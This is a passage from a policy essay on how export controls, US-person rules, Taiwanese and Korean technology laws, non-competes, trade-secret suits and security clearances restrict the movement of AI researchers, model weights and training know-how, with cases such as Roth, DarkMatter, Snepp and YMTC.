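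Because the entry classed weights as technology, showing them to a foreign employee in California could, on paper, be a deemed export. BIS (2025) exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries, an exemption that would have been unnecessary if the control had not covered deemed exports. The term included people whose employment would last at least a year and some long-term contractors who worked full time for the company and had signed a non-disclosure certification.

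The exemption thus covered a Chinese researcher with an ordinary job at OpenAI, but not an intern from Beijing who came for three months or a foreign employee in the California office of a company based in India. Giving either of them access to the weights would have required a licence once companies had to comply. In practice, most of the foreign staff whom a frontier lab would have trusted with its weights were exempt.

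The entry covered the weights but not the knowledge of how to produce them. The rule addressed training methods elsewhere, in the security conditions for companies that wanted advance approval to build data centres abroad. BIS required those companies to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as the weights. They also had to deny unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. A lab that did not seek this approval had no duty to follow these conditions.

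The AI Diffusion Rule did not require compliance with most of its provisions until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, noted that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement. The office also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

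Formal repeal took longer than the department had suggested. BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS eventually rescinded the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and describes the earlier rule as one that "has never been enforced". The control on weights, ECCN 4E091, had been in the regulations for 22 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it is among the provisions BIS removed.

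### Chip designs and training recipes

The list still includes advanced AI chips and the technology for developing and producing them. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept licence requirements for exports to China and added new ones for five other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Some employees of an AI company that designs its own chips therefore work with listed technology every day.

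Even for chips, a company does not always need a licence to share listed technology with its own foreign staff. BIS gives one or more reasons for each control, such as national security or regional stability, and these affect who needs a licence. When it introduced the AI-chip controls in October 2022, BIS exempted deemed exports from the new regional-stability requirement. Older national-security controls on semiconductor technology do apply to foreign employees. Before a Chinese engineer joins a chip team, the company's lawyer would have to check both the entry and the reason for control in the current regulations.

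Training methods have no comparable entry. The list generally controls technology by linking it to a listed item, so a chip design is listed because the chip is. A training recipe is information about how to make a model, and no entry now covers frontier models in general. The recipe might still need a licence in unusual circumstances, such as when the model is designed for a weapon or the recipient is a prohibited military user. Code optimised for a listed chip could also be harder to classify, because it may reveal something about the chip. But a learning-rate schedule, a mixture of training data or the warning signs of a failing run would normally be EAR99.

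BIS has never listed machine-learning methods in general for export control, although it considered doing so. In November 2018 it asked for comments on which emerging technologies to control, and its candidates included neural networks, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Companies and universities warned that broad controls would damage American research. In January 2020 BIS controlled one narrow kind of AI software, for automating the analysis of satellite and other geographic images.

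### Three people at one lab

A Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a frontier lab in San Francisco to help train its next model. His colleagues can teach him everything they know about training without a licence, because none of it is on the export control list. Then he asks to move to the team that designs the company's chips. Because of his nationality and immigration status, the company must check whether each kind of technology he would see requires a licence. It may have to keep him out of some meetings and folders until BIS decides. Any licence will probably come with conditions on what he may see.

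Deemed export rules do not let the US government stop a Chinese researcher from going home, whether or not he has a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats controlled technology as exported to China when he learns it in the United States, so by granting a licence it accepts that he might take the knowledge there. He would still need authorisation to take controlled design files with him or have a former colleague email them to Beijing, because moving files out of the country is an ordinary export.

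His teammate was also born in China and still has a Chinese passport, but she is a permanent resident of the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) stated that the deemed-export rule did not apply to permanent residents, and the current rules exclude them from the definition of a foreign person, so she can work on the chips from her first day. Her employer also cannot require citizenship as a precaution, because American law forbids most employers to discriminate against permanent residents in this way. General Motors paid to settle such a case with the Justice Department in 2023, after mixing its export checks with its hiring procedures.

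If a researcher from Shanghai with US permanent residency gives it up and moves back, she becomes a foreign person. Her former colleagues would then need a licence to tell her anything new that BIS controls for China. The deemed-export rule would not have applied to what she had already learned, and they could not take that knowledge back.

The third member of the team is an American citizen who leaves for a lab in London. She needed no licence to learn what she knows, and she needs none to leave. The chip technology, however, is American and stays under BIS's jurisdiction wherever it goes. If she explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in London, BIS may treat that as a re-export to China. The training methods she knows don't raise this problem, although separate rules limit some of the work Americans may do for foreign employers.

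The rule therefore restricts new foreign recruits the most, though they may know the least. It does not apply to a citizen who has spent ten years at the lab, even if her departure would help a competitor far more. That may be reasonable for a government that mainly fears foreign employees will take chip designs home, but the rule does little for one that wants to keep experienced people from resuming their work elsewhere.

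### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japan used to base its licensing rule on residence. A foreign national counted as a resident after six months in the country, or on starting work at an office there, and an employer could then share controlled technology with them without a licence. The government worried that the rule missed people who lived in Japan but answered to someone abroad.

Since 1 May 2022 Japan has also required licences for sharing controlled technology with residents who are under strong foreign influence. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry describes three such groups: people who work under contract for a foreign government or company and owe it obedience or a duty of care; people who receive a large financial benefit from a foreign government, with a quarter of annual income as the benchmark; and people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.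 The rule applies regardless of nationality, so it covers Japanese citizens too.

The result would be different for some of the people in San Francisco if the lab were in Tokyo. A Chinese engineer who had settled in Japan and had no ties to a foreign employer or government could see controlled chip designs without a licence. A Japanese professor who advised the lab while holding a paid post at a university in Beijing might need one. Under the American rule, the Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence, but an American citizen paid by a Beijing university does not.

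The Japanese test fits the risk better, since a second salary is a more direct sign of divided loyalty than nationality. But it is harder to apply, because an employer can check nationality on a passport but learns about outside income mostly by asking. The ministry's guidance relies heavily on written declarations from staff and on company rules about second jobs, and somebody secretly working for a foreign government is unlikely to declare it. Like the American rule, Japan's applies only to listed technology, so it adds little control over training methods.

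### Licences, audits and a prison sentence

The Commerce Department has run a small licensing system and refused very few applications. GAO's 2002 audit found that the department approved 822 deemed-export applications and rejected three in fiscal year 2001. Chinese nationals have long been the largest group of recipients. A 1995 executive order gives the reviewing agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, so a new employee may wait months to start part of a job.

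The three rejections may understate how often the rules stopped employers from doing what they wanted, because an employer that expected a refusal could hire someone else, assign the person to other work, or withdraw the application. The auditors worried more about what happened outside the applications. The department attached security conditions to almost all of its licences, but its staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance. It screened thousands of visa applications from abroad for signs of unlicensed sharing and found 160 cases to pursue, but could not readily establish what had become of them. It did not screen people already in the country who changed to a work visa.

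In 2011 GAO again found that the department could make better use of immigration records. Both audits are old, and the department may have improved since. Releases are still hard to detect because most happen in ordinary conversation and leave no trace. Enforcement depends largely on employers reporting their own violations, and penalties are often modest. Intevac, a Californian maker of hard-disk production equipment, agreed to a civil penalty in 2014 over claims that it had shared controlled technology with a Russian employee without a licence.

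The best-known criminal case ended much more severely. John Reece Roth was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasmas, or electrically charged gases. A local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices to control airflow over the wings of military drones, and Roth did part of the work at the university. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to the project's technical data. In 2006 he also took project documents on a lecture trip to China, and while there he had a paper containing project data emailed to him through a Chinese professor's account.

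The university's export-control officer had warned Roth that the work was restricted. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of illegal arms exports, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the official munitions list.

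People often cite Roth's case as a warning about deemed exports. He went to prison partly for sharing data with his own students in Tennessee, but he was working on a military contract, had received a clear warning, and broke the State Department's arms-export rules, not BIS's rules on civilian technology. By contrast, neither set of rules normally requires a licence for an engineer to tell a Chinese colleague how to stabilise a commercial training run.

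### Proposals to control AI know-how

On 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, US Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader control. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban the export of AI technology and intellectual property to China and the import of Chinese AI technology. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research and development in China or with Chinese universities and companies. Individuals who broke the export ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

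The bill would not depend on the control list, so it could cover the training methods that BIS has not controlled. It would also cover much that is already public and, read literally, might stop an American from writing a paper with a co-author at Tsinghua. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely in the few weeks left.

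The ENFORCE Act of 2024, an earlier and more targeted bill, would have given BIS clearer authority to control exports of advanced AI systems and to require licences for Americans who helped foreigners develop them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in May 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Most AI export bills introduced since then, including the Remote Access Security Act, concern chips and computing power.

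BIS could act without any of these bills. The regulations let it put a technology on the list temporarily while officials decide how to classify it, as it did with the image-analysis software in 2020. BIS could list certain training methods in the same way, and labs might then need licences to teach them to Chinese staff. It would first have to describe those methods precisely enough for an engineer to recognise one in conversation. It would also have to decide what to do about the Chinese researchers who already know them.

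## Rules that limit whom a researcher may work for abroad

American engineers may join a foreign lab without a licence, in most cases even one in Beijing. Once there, they face much tighter restrictions on chipmaking and espionage than on training AI models. Taiwan and South Korea have their own rules, centred on chips, and private employers use contracts and lawsuits to limit whom their staff may work for next.

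### The US-person rule

Export controls usually apply to goods and technology, but Section 744.6 of the American export regulations restricts US persons: citizens, permanent residents and protected persons such as refugees wherever they live, organisations formed under American law, and anyone who is in the United States. The rule therefore covers an American who has lived in Shanghai for twenty years, as well as a Chinese student at Stanford until she leaves the country.

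The rule first applied to weapons work. A US person needs a licence from BIS to support foreign work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons, according to *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. The same applies to military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. "Support" includes any employment that the person knows may assist such work, so it could cover a bookkeeper at a missile factory.

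In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to advanced chipmaking in China. It used its existing power to notify US persons that an activity could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, and issued such a notice for work at Chinese plants that made advanced chips. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) records that BIS published the notice on 7 October and that the limits on US persons took effect five days later.

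The chip provision covers items that American export law does not otherwise control. A US person working for a Chinese company needs a licence to help send a Korean machine to an advanced Chinese plant or repair it there, even if the machine has nothing American in it. "Items" include technology, so the provision can also cover passing on a foreign supplier's process recipe. It now applies to people who authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the equipment. It excludes clerical staff, such as someone who arranges the freight, and does not cover published information or fundamental research.

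A licence would let the person do the work, but BIS applies a presumption of denial to most applications involving China. It considers some case by case, for instance when an uncontrolled product would serve the same purpose. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Americans leave Chinese chip plants

American engineers began to leave Chinese chip factories (fabs) within days, before BIS had charged anyone. Staff of KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which supply chipmaking machines, started pulling out over one weekend that October, according to a Taiwanese report that Asia Times relayed. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

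Chinese chip companies had more to lose, because Americans ran some of them. According to Jeong's *What about US export controls*, the Wall Street Journal searched the filings and websites of 16 such companies and found 43 Americans in senior posts, mostly chief executives, vice presidents and the like. Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several affected executives had worked in the American industry and become US citizens before returning to China. Gordon (2022) estimated that the rule could force hundreds of Chinese-American executives to choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

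The clearest case is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large maker of memory chips, which asked its American staff to resign. Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* reports that several had already left China, but that nobody outside the company knew how many would have to go. Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice* cites a senior YMTC engineer who said that some of them had been central to the company's breakthroughs in flash memory. Semiconductor Digest described "mass withdrawals" and listed resignations at YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and others, but gave no numbers. The only firm count is therefore the 43 executives the rule put at risk, which doesn't show how many people left.

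Zhang's *Tech war* reported that two American citizens left the board of AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chip-production equipment, months after the rule took effect, citing "personal reasons". Two more AMEC executives with American citizenship later gave up their technical roles but stayed with the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. AMEC's founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, kept his post and changed his nationality. The company's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen, while earlier reports had listed him as American. There are no reliable figures on how many others changed nationality.

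It is hard to say how much the departures slowed Chinese chipmaking, because YMTC lost American staff and much of its access to American equipment within about two months. The company still kept advancing. The analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC memory chip with 232 layers in late 2022 and one with about 270 in early 2025.

BIS later narrowed the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* initially predicted that it would make engineering research for Chinese chip companies "very difficult, if not impossible" for US persons. In October 2023 BIS refined the limits on US persons and wrote its earlier guidance into the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The chip provision no longer applies to people working for companies based in the United States or listed friendly countries, unless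 a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of the employer. For example, an American who services machines for ASML is exempt, but would need a licence to do the same work as a freelancer for a Chinese firm.

Some of the people who stopped work in October 2022 could therefore have continued under the 2023 text. Employers facing severe penalties and an unclear rule tend to withdraw everyone who might be covered, so such a rule is powerful in its first weeks but also rather indiscriminate.

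### No equivalent for training AI models

No similar rule covers people who train AI models. The closest is a policy statement of 13 May 2025, issued on the day the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In it, BIS warned that a US person might need a licence for any service or employment that may assist the training of AI models for companies based in China. The warning applies only if the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it is not a general ban on joining a company such as DeepSeek.

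An engineer who improves a shopping assistant at Alibaba has no such knowledge. Someone who trains a general-purpose model probably doesn't either, although she can't be sure. BIS treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and it forbids deliberate ignorance. If her employer signed a contract with a military intelligence unit, she might have to stop work on a model she had been training lawfully the week before.

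BIS could try to extend the rule to AI as it did to chips, by giving notice that training frontier models in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. It made a similar argument for the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress was less sure that BIS had this power, and the lapsed ENFORCE Act would have settled the doubt. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) suggested that the power could be used, for example, to make top American labs run security checks before working with labs linked to the Chinese military.

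The House committee had backed the bill by 43 votes to 3, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese policy observers expected the bill to push American citizens and permanent residents out of Chinese AI companies and to hurt China's AI talent in the short term. Senator Hawley's stalled bill would outright forbid them from working for those companies.

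Newer rules have not closed this gap. The Treasury Department's 2024 rule, which Wiseman (2024) covers in *Biden to stop U.S. citizens from helping China's AI sector find talent*, restricts American investment in Chinese AI. It does not stop Americans from working for Chinese AI companies, and it exempts shares they receive as pay. Morrison Foerster lists the main changes in the November 2026 export rule, and none of them limits where Americans may work.

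The government can act quickly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter placing controls on the release of two Anthropic models to foreign persons, then lifted the controls on 30 June. A letter restricting researchers would need a different legal basis, but it could arrive with as little warning.

### Former intelligence staff

American law is stricter with people who have worked for US intelligence agencies, largely because of events in the United Arab Emirates. In 2019 Reuters revealed that the Emirates had hired more than a dozen former American operatives to hack dissidents, journalists and Americans (Alper, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies*). Three of those involved, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled with the Justice Department in September 2021.

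The three men had served in American intelligence or the military. They joined an American contractor in the Emirates that had a State Department licence for its services, then moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that paid more and had no such licence. There they helped build tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Under American arms-export rules, that kind of help counts as a defence service, which needs a licence even if the provider never sends anything out of the United States. The men continued the work despite warnings about this requirement.

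Baier, Adams and Gericke agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million: $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000 respectively. They also had to cooperate with investigators, accept limits on future work and give up any future American security clearance. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. None of them went to prison. The payments were probably small compared with what the men had earned, but without clearances they could no longer do much of the work in their profession in the United States.

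Congress responded in 2022 with a law that bars people who leave sensitive intelligence posts from doing national-security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government, or for a company it controls or largely finances, for 30 months. The ban is permanent for China, Russia and a few other countries. Former staff must also report certain foreign jobs to their old agency, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The law covers contractors, so it could apply to an AI engineer whose company lent her to an intelligence agency, but it does not apply to researchers who never held a sensitive intelligence post, however much they know about training models.

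The US-person rule covers foreign military intelligence but not civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. Congress gave BIS the power to include them in 2022, and BIS proposed rules in 2024 but never finished them. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), six members of Congress from both parties complained that foreign intelligence agencies could still legally hire consultants in the United States and buy American AI technology. An engineer who passed on classified or export-controlled information would break other laws, but an ordinary consulting contract with the ministry might not break any export rule.

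### Taiwan's approval rule for trips to the mainland

Since 2022 amendments to its law on relations with mainland China, Taiwan has required people who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set share of the cost to get official approval before entering the mainland. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work. It applies to any visit, including a holiday, and anyone who goes without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (very roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000).

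Because of the funding condition, an engineer on a state-funded chip project needs approval, while one who does similar work at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, on the company's own money does not. The government published its first list of core technologies in December 2023. Its 22 entries covered defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, and included chip production at 14 nanometres and below but not training AI models.

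The National Security Act, a separate law also amended in 2022, covers disclosure regardless of who funded the work. Anyone who steals core technology for the benefit of China or another foreign power can go to prison for five to twelve years. Taking it for use abroad without helping a foreign power carries a sentence of three to ten years.

The first major prosecution involved a Japanese supplier, not mainland China. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over information about its most advanced, 2-nanometre production process. They accused one of them, who had moved to the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, of getting the information from former colleagues to help his new employer win equipment orders, and they asked for a 14-year sentence. Requiring travel approval would not have prevented the leak, because the information went to the supplier's office in Taiwan.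 TSMC detected it by monitoring its staff's file access.

Taiwan has published no figures showing whether leaks fell after 2022. Investigators have opened many cases against mainland chip companies that recruit Taiwanese engineers through disguised local offices, which suggests that these companies find it easier to hire engineers in Taiwan than to bring them to the mainland.

### South Korea's designated specialists

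South Korea relies more on prison sentences. Its industrial technology law, in force since 2007, protects more than 70 "national core technologies", mostly in fields such as chips, displays, batteries and shipbuilding. A company needs government approval to export one that it developed with state money, and must report exports of the others in advance. A person who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million), and prosecutors have had to prove only that the person knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was the person's aim.

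A second law, in force since August 2022, lets companies that hold "strategic technologies" ask the government to designate key employees as specialists. The company may then sign a contract with a specialist that bars them from moving to a foreign competitor for a set period and requires them to provide information about later jobs. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the ministry for the specialist's records of entering and leaving the country. The government helps the employer write a stronger contract and check that the specialist follows it, but does not itself forbid the specialist to leave.

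Korean courts were lenient for years. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, found that about 61 per cent of 33 first-instance judgments under the industrial technology law in 2021 were acquittals and 27 per cent were suspended sentences. New guidelines in July 2024 raised the longest recommended sentence for leaking core technology abroad to 18 years. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, an unusually heavy punishment at the time.

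Police recorded more cases of technology leaking abroad each year, from 9 in 2021 to 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. This increase is weak evidence that the laws failed, because police were putting more effort into such cases and Chinese demand for Korean engineers was growing. The figures also don't support the claim that heavier penalties reduced leaks, though the longest sentences are too recent to have affected them much.

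### Non-competes and trade-secret suits

Employers can impose similar limits by contract. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor after leaving, usually for six months to two years. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British researchers to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Much of what a researcher knows about training AI models can go out of date during a year away from frontier work.

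Courts can be slow to enforce non-compete agreements. A researcher who left the Korean memory maker SK Hynix in July 2022 had agreed not to join a competitor for two years, but then took a job at its American rival Micron. A Seoul court ordered the researcher to stop working there in early 2024, when less than five months of the two years remained, and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day the researcher disobeyed.

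California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, has refused to enforce non-competes against employees since the nineteenth century. Since January 2024, state law has also voided non-competes that employees signed elsewhere and let workers sue employers who try to enforce them. Most other states allow non-competes within limits. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a federal ban in 2024, but it never took effect because a court in Texas struck it down and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

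Californian labs can still sue over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. A training recipe can qualify, but an engineer's general skill cannot. Under federal law, an injunction may not prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, "not merely on the information the person knows". Californian courts also refuse to assume that an employee who knows secrets will inevitably use them in a similar job.

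In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped build its Grok models and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device and tried to hide it. In early September, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered him to hand over his devices and temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files. For at least a few weeks, the order worked much like a non-compete. But it depended on evidence about files, and xAI would have had little case against an engineer who left with only what he remembered. In February 2026, the same judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, with permission to refile, because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself took or used its secrets.

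### Catching people who have already left

The US-person rule depends on the job a person holds, so a breach is easiest to spot when the job is public. Reporters found the 43 Americans at Chinese chip companies by reading filings and websites. An engineer would be much harder to find if they had no public title and a subsidiary paid them under a different job description. Breaches of non-competes are also harder to detect when the job isn't public, and a former employer has no power to demand a foreign company's staff list.

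Taiwan's rule applies when a researcher travels to mainland China. Officials can see a direct flight to Shanghai, but they may miss the trip if the traveller flies to Tokyo first. Taiwanese visitors enter the mainland on a card issued by Chinese authorities, so the trip need not leave a stamp in their Taiwanese passports.

Trade-secret and technology-leak laws apply when somebody takes or discloses information, which investigators can often trace if the person copied files. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. Google searched his network activity after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of one of the start-ups. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, shortly before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and a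 jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In a Korean case of December 2025, prosecutors accused a former Samsung researcher of copying hundreds of production steps into a notebook by hand, which is harder to trace because file logs don't record it.

All of these tools are much weaker against a person who never comes back. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an American who broke the US-person rule in Shanghai would mainly risk arrest on a later trip to the United States or to a country that would extradite her. South Korea has an extradition treaty with China, but Beijing has little reason to return an engineer whose knowledge it wants. Fines and civil judgments can be collected only from property at home or in places that recognise the judgment.

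People with families, houses or shares in their old country still have good reason to obey. So do companies that need American customers or equipment, which may explain why YMTC asked staff to leave instead of hiding them. A researcher with none of these ties can also give up her citizenship and live abroad, as Yin did. The US-person rule then no longer covers her new work, though prosecutors could still charge her for what she did before.

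## Security clearances and lifelong secrecy duties

Americans who give up their citizenship and work abroad are no longer covered by the US-person rule, but they are still bound by any secrecy agreement they signed with the US government when they received a security clearance. Most people who train AI models have never needed a clearance, because the methods they use belong to private companies. Since 2024, several people have proposed changing that.

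### From sponsor to continuous vetting

Nobody can apply for a clearance alone. A government agency, or a company that does classified work for one, must sponsor the person and offer them a job that requires it. According to RAND, an American research institute, the candidate then completes a questionnaire and gives fingerprints. After an initial screening, she may receive an interim clearance and start some of the work. Investigators meanwhile check her record and may interview her, and officials use their findings to decide whether she is eligible, a stage known as adjudication.

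The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85 per cent of clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Officials look for reasons someone might give away secrets or be pressured into doing so, such as heavy debts or close relatives who work for a foreign government. A loyal candidate can be refused a clearance because a brother serves in the Chinese army.

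Clearance holders used to go years between full checks. DCSA has now moved most of them to continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records alert security staff to new problems. It stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

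### Travel, foreign friends and the right to leave

Clearance holders also have duties outside the office, many of which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017). Before a private trip abroad, a clearance holder must submit an itinerary and normally wait for approval, though she can report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico afterwards. Her agency can refuse a trip if it thinks the risk to her or to classified information is unacceptable.

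She must also report continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation, but not casual contact in public. At Top Secret level, she must also report foreign bank accounts, foreign property, a marriage, and any foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days. Everyone with a clearance must report certain behaviour by cleared colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or unwillingness to follow security rules.

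The travel rules create a lot of paperwork. DCSA's guidance *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* describes a tool that lets companies upload trips in bulk, because contractors have more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. At a frontier lab, where many of an engineer's friends may be foreign colleagues, the rule on reporting foreign relationships would add many more reports.

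But the directive does not take away the right to leave the country. If a clearance holder travels without approval, her agency can discipline her and revoke her clearance, and she would then probably lose her job. The directive creates no criminal penalty for the trip and gives border officers no power to stop her. She can also resign, lose her access to classified information, and fly out the next day without asking permission. The Soviet Union, by contrast, treated past access to secrets as a reason to refuse people exit for years.

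The standard non-disclosure agreement for classified information binds a researcher for life, even after she resigns, unless the government releases her in writing. People with access to the most closely held intelligence also agree to submit certain writing for official review before they publish it. According to the Fourth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, agencies use this prepublication review to remove classified or otherwise sensitive information from the work of current and former employees.

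The system restricts millions of intelligence employees and military personnel, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a case page by the Knight Institute, one of the two groups that brought the challenge. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2022), the government relied on a 1980 decision to defend the system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022.

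### Frank Snepp's book

That decision concerned Frank Snepp, who joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He made a similar promise when he left in 1976. He then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam, without showing it to the agency first. The government sued him, although it conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

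In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Snepp had broken his agreement by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. It imposed a constructive trust, which required him to hand over everything he earned from the book, including about $60,000 he had already received. The majority preferred this remedy partly because a trial over damages might force the CIA to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect.

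Three justices dissented. John Paul Stevens compared the agreement to a private employee's non-compete and objected that the Court was deciding a novel question summarily. The majority replied that the law on non-competes was irrelevant to a contract the CIA's director made under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources. An AI company has no such duty, so it could not expect a court to treat its confidentiality agreements as generously.

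Taking profits works well against an author with an American publisher but less well against someone who has left the country. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, told his employer he needed medical leave and flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong, where he gave journalists classified documents. Holding a clearance did not give anyone at the airport a reason to stop him. When he published a memoir in 2019, the government sued him on the same basis as Snepp and won a judgment for more than $5 million, but by then he was living in Russia.

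An engineer who explained a classified method to a new employer in Beijing would have no American royalties for a court to seize. Prosecutors could charge her under the espionage laws, which carry long prison sentences, but while she stayed in China they would have as little power over her as they have over someone who breaks the US-person rule there.

### Secrets that need no signature

Snepp had agreed to his restrictions. Two American laws can impose secrecy on people who have never worked for the government.

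The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers often call this information "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who worked it out. The government reads the Act to mean that a retired physicist who designed a workable bomb on her own would possess Restricted Data as soon as she wrote the design down. It relied on the Act in 1979 when it tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

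The legal category of Restricted Data might cover a model's answer to a question about bomb design, but it does not cover the method of training the model. Congress could pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act for AI, though officials would find it much harder to apply. When that Act passed in 1946, the government controlled nearly all American work on nuclear weapons, whereas private companies in several countries now do most frontier AI research, and some publish their methods.

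Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens each patent application for sensitive subjects and refers some applications to a government agency (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The current list of subjects is classified, and a 1971 list included inflatable boats and solar generators, so an inventor may not know that her work is sensitive.

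The government can renew a secrecy order every year without limit, and an inventor who breaks one risks a fine and prison. Inventors under an order can ask for compensation, but Nestor cites a 1980 House report that found this right "more illusory than real". One type of order mainly forbids disclosures that would break export law, while a stricter type makes the inventor treat the application like any other classified document, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

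The latest available count, from a short talk by a patent attorney in February, is 6,543 secrecy orders in effect (Hansen, *Your patent sucks*, 2026). Patent Office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored most of them. It imposes very few on private inventors, with none in 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in 2025.

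The Act has little effect on frontier AI because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never sends it to the Patent Office.

### The case for clearing lab staff

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American labs were in effect handing their most important secrets to China. In the short term he worried more about training methods than model weights, since a rival that had the methods could build its own models. He wrote that thousands of people could see these secrets with almost no background checks. He wanted security clearances, constant monitoring and strict separation of information. He also wanted staff to have much less freedom to leave, but did not say whether he meant leaving the job or the country.

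RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, from May 2024, was more cautious and covered less. It described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. It recommended that companies give fewer people access to the weights and set up programmes to detect disloyal insiders. These measures protect weights, which are files on known computers, better than they protect know-how, which engineers carry in their heads.

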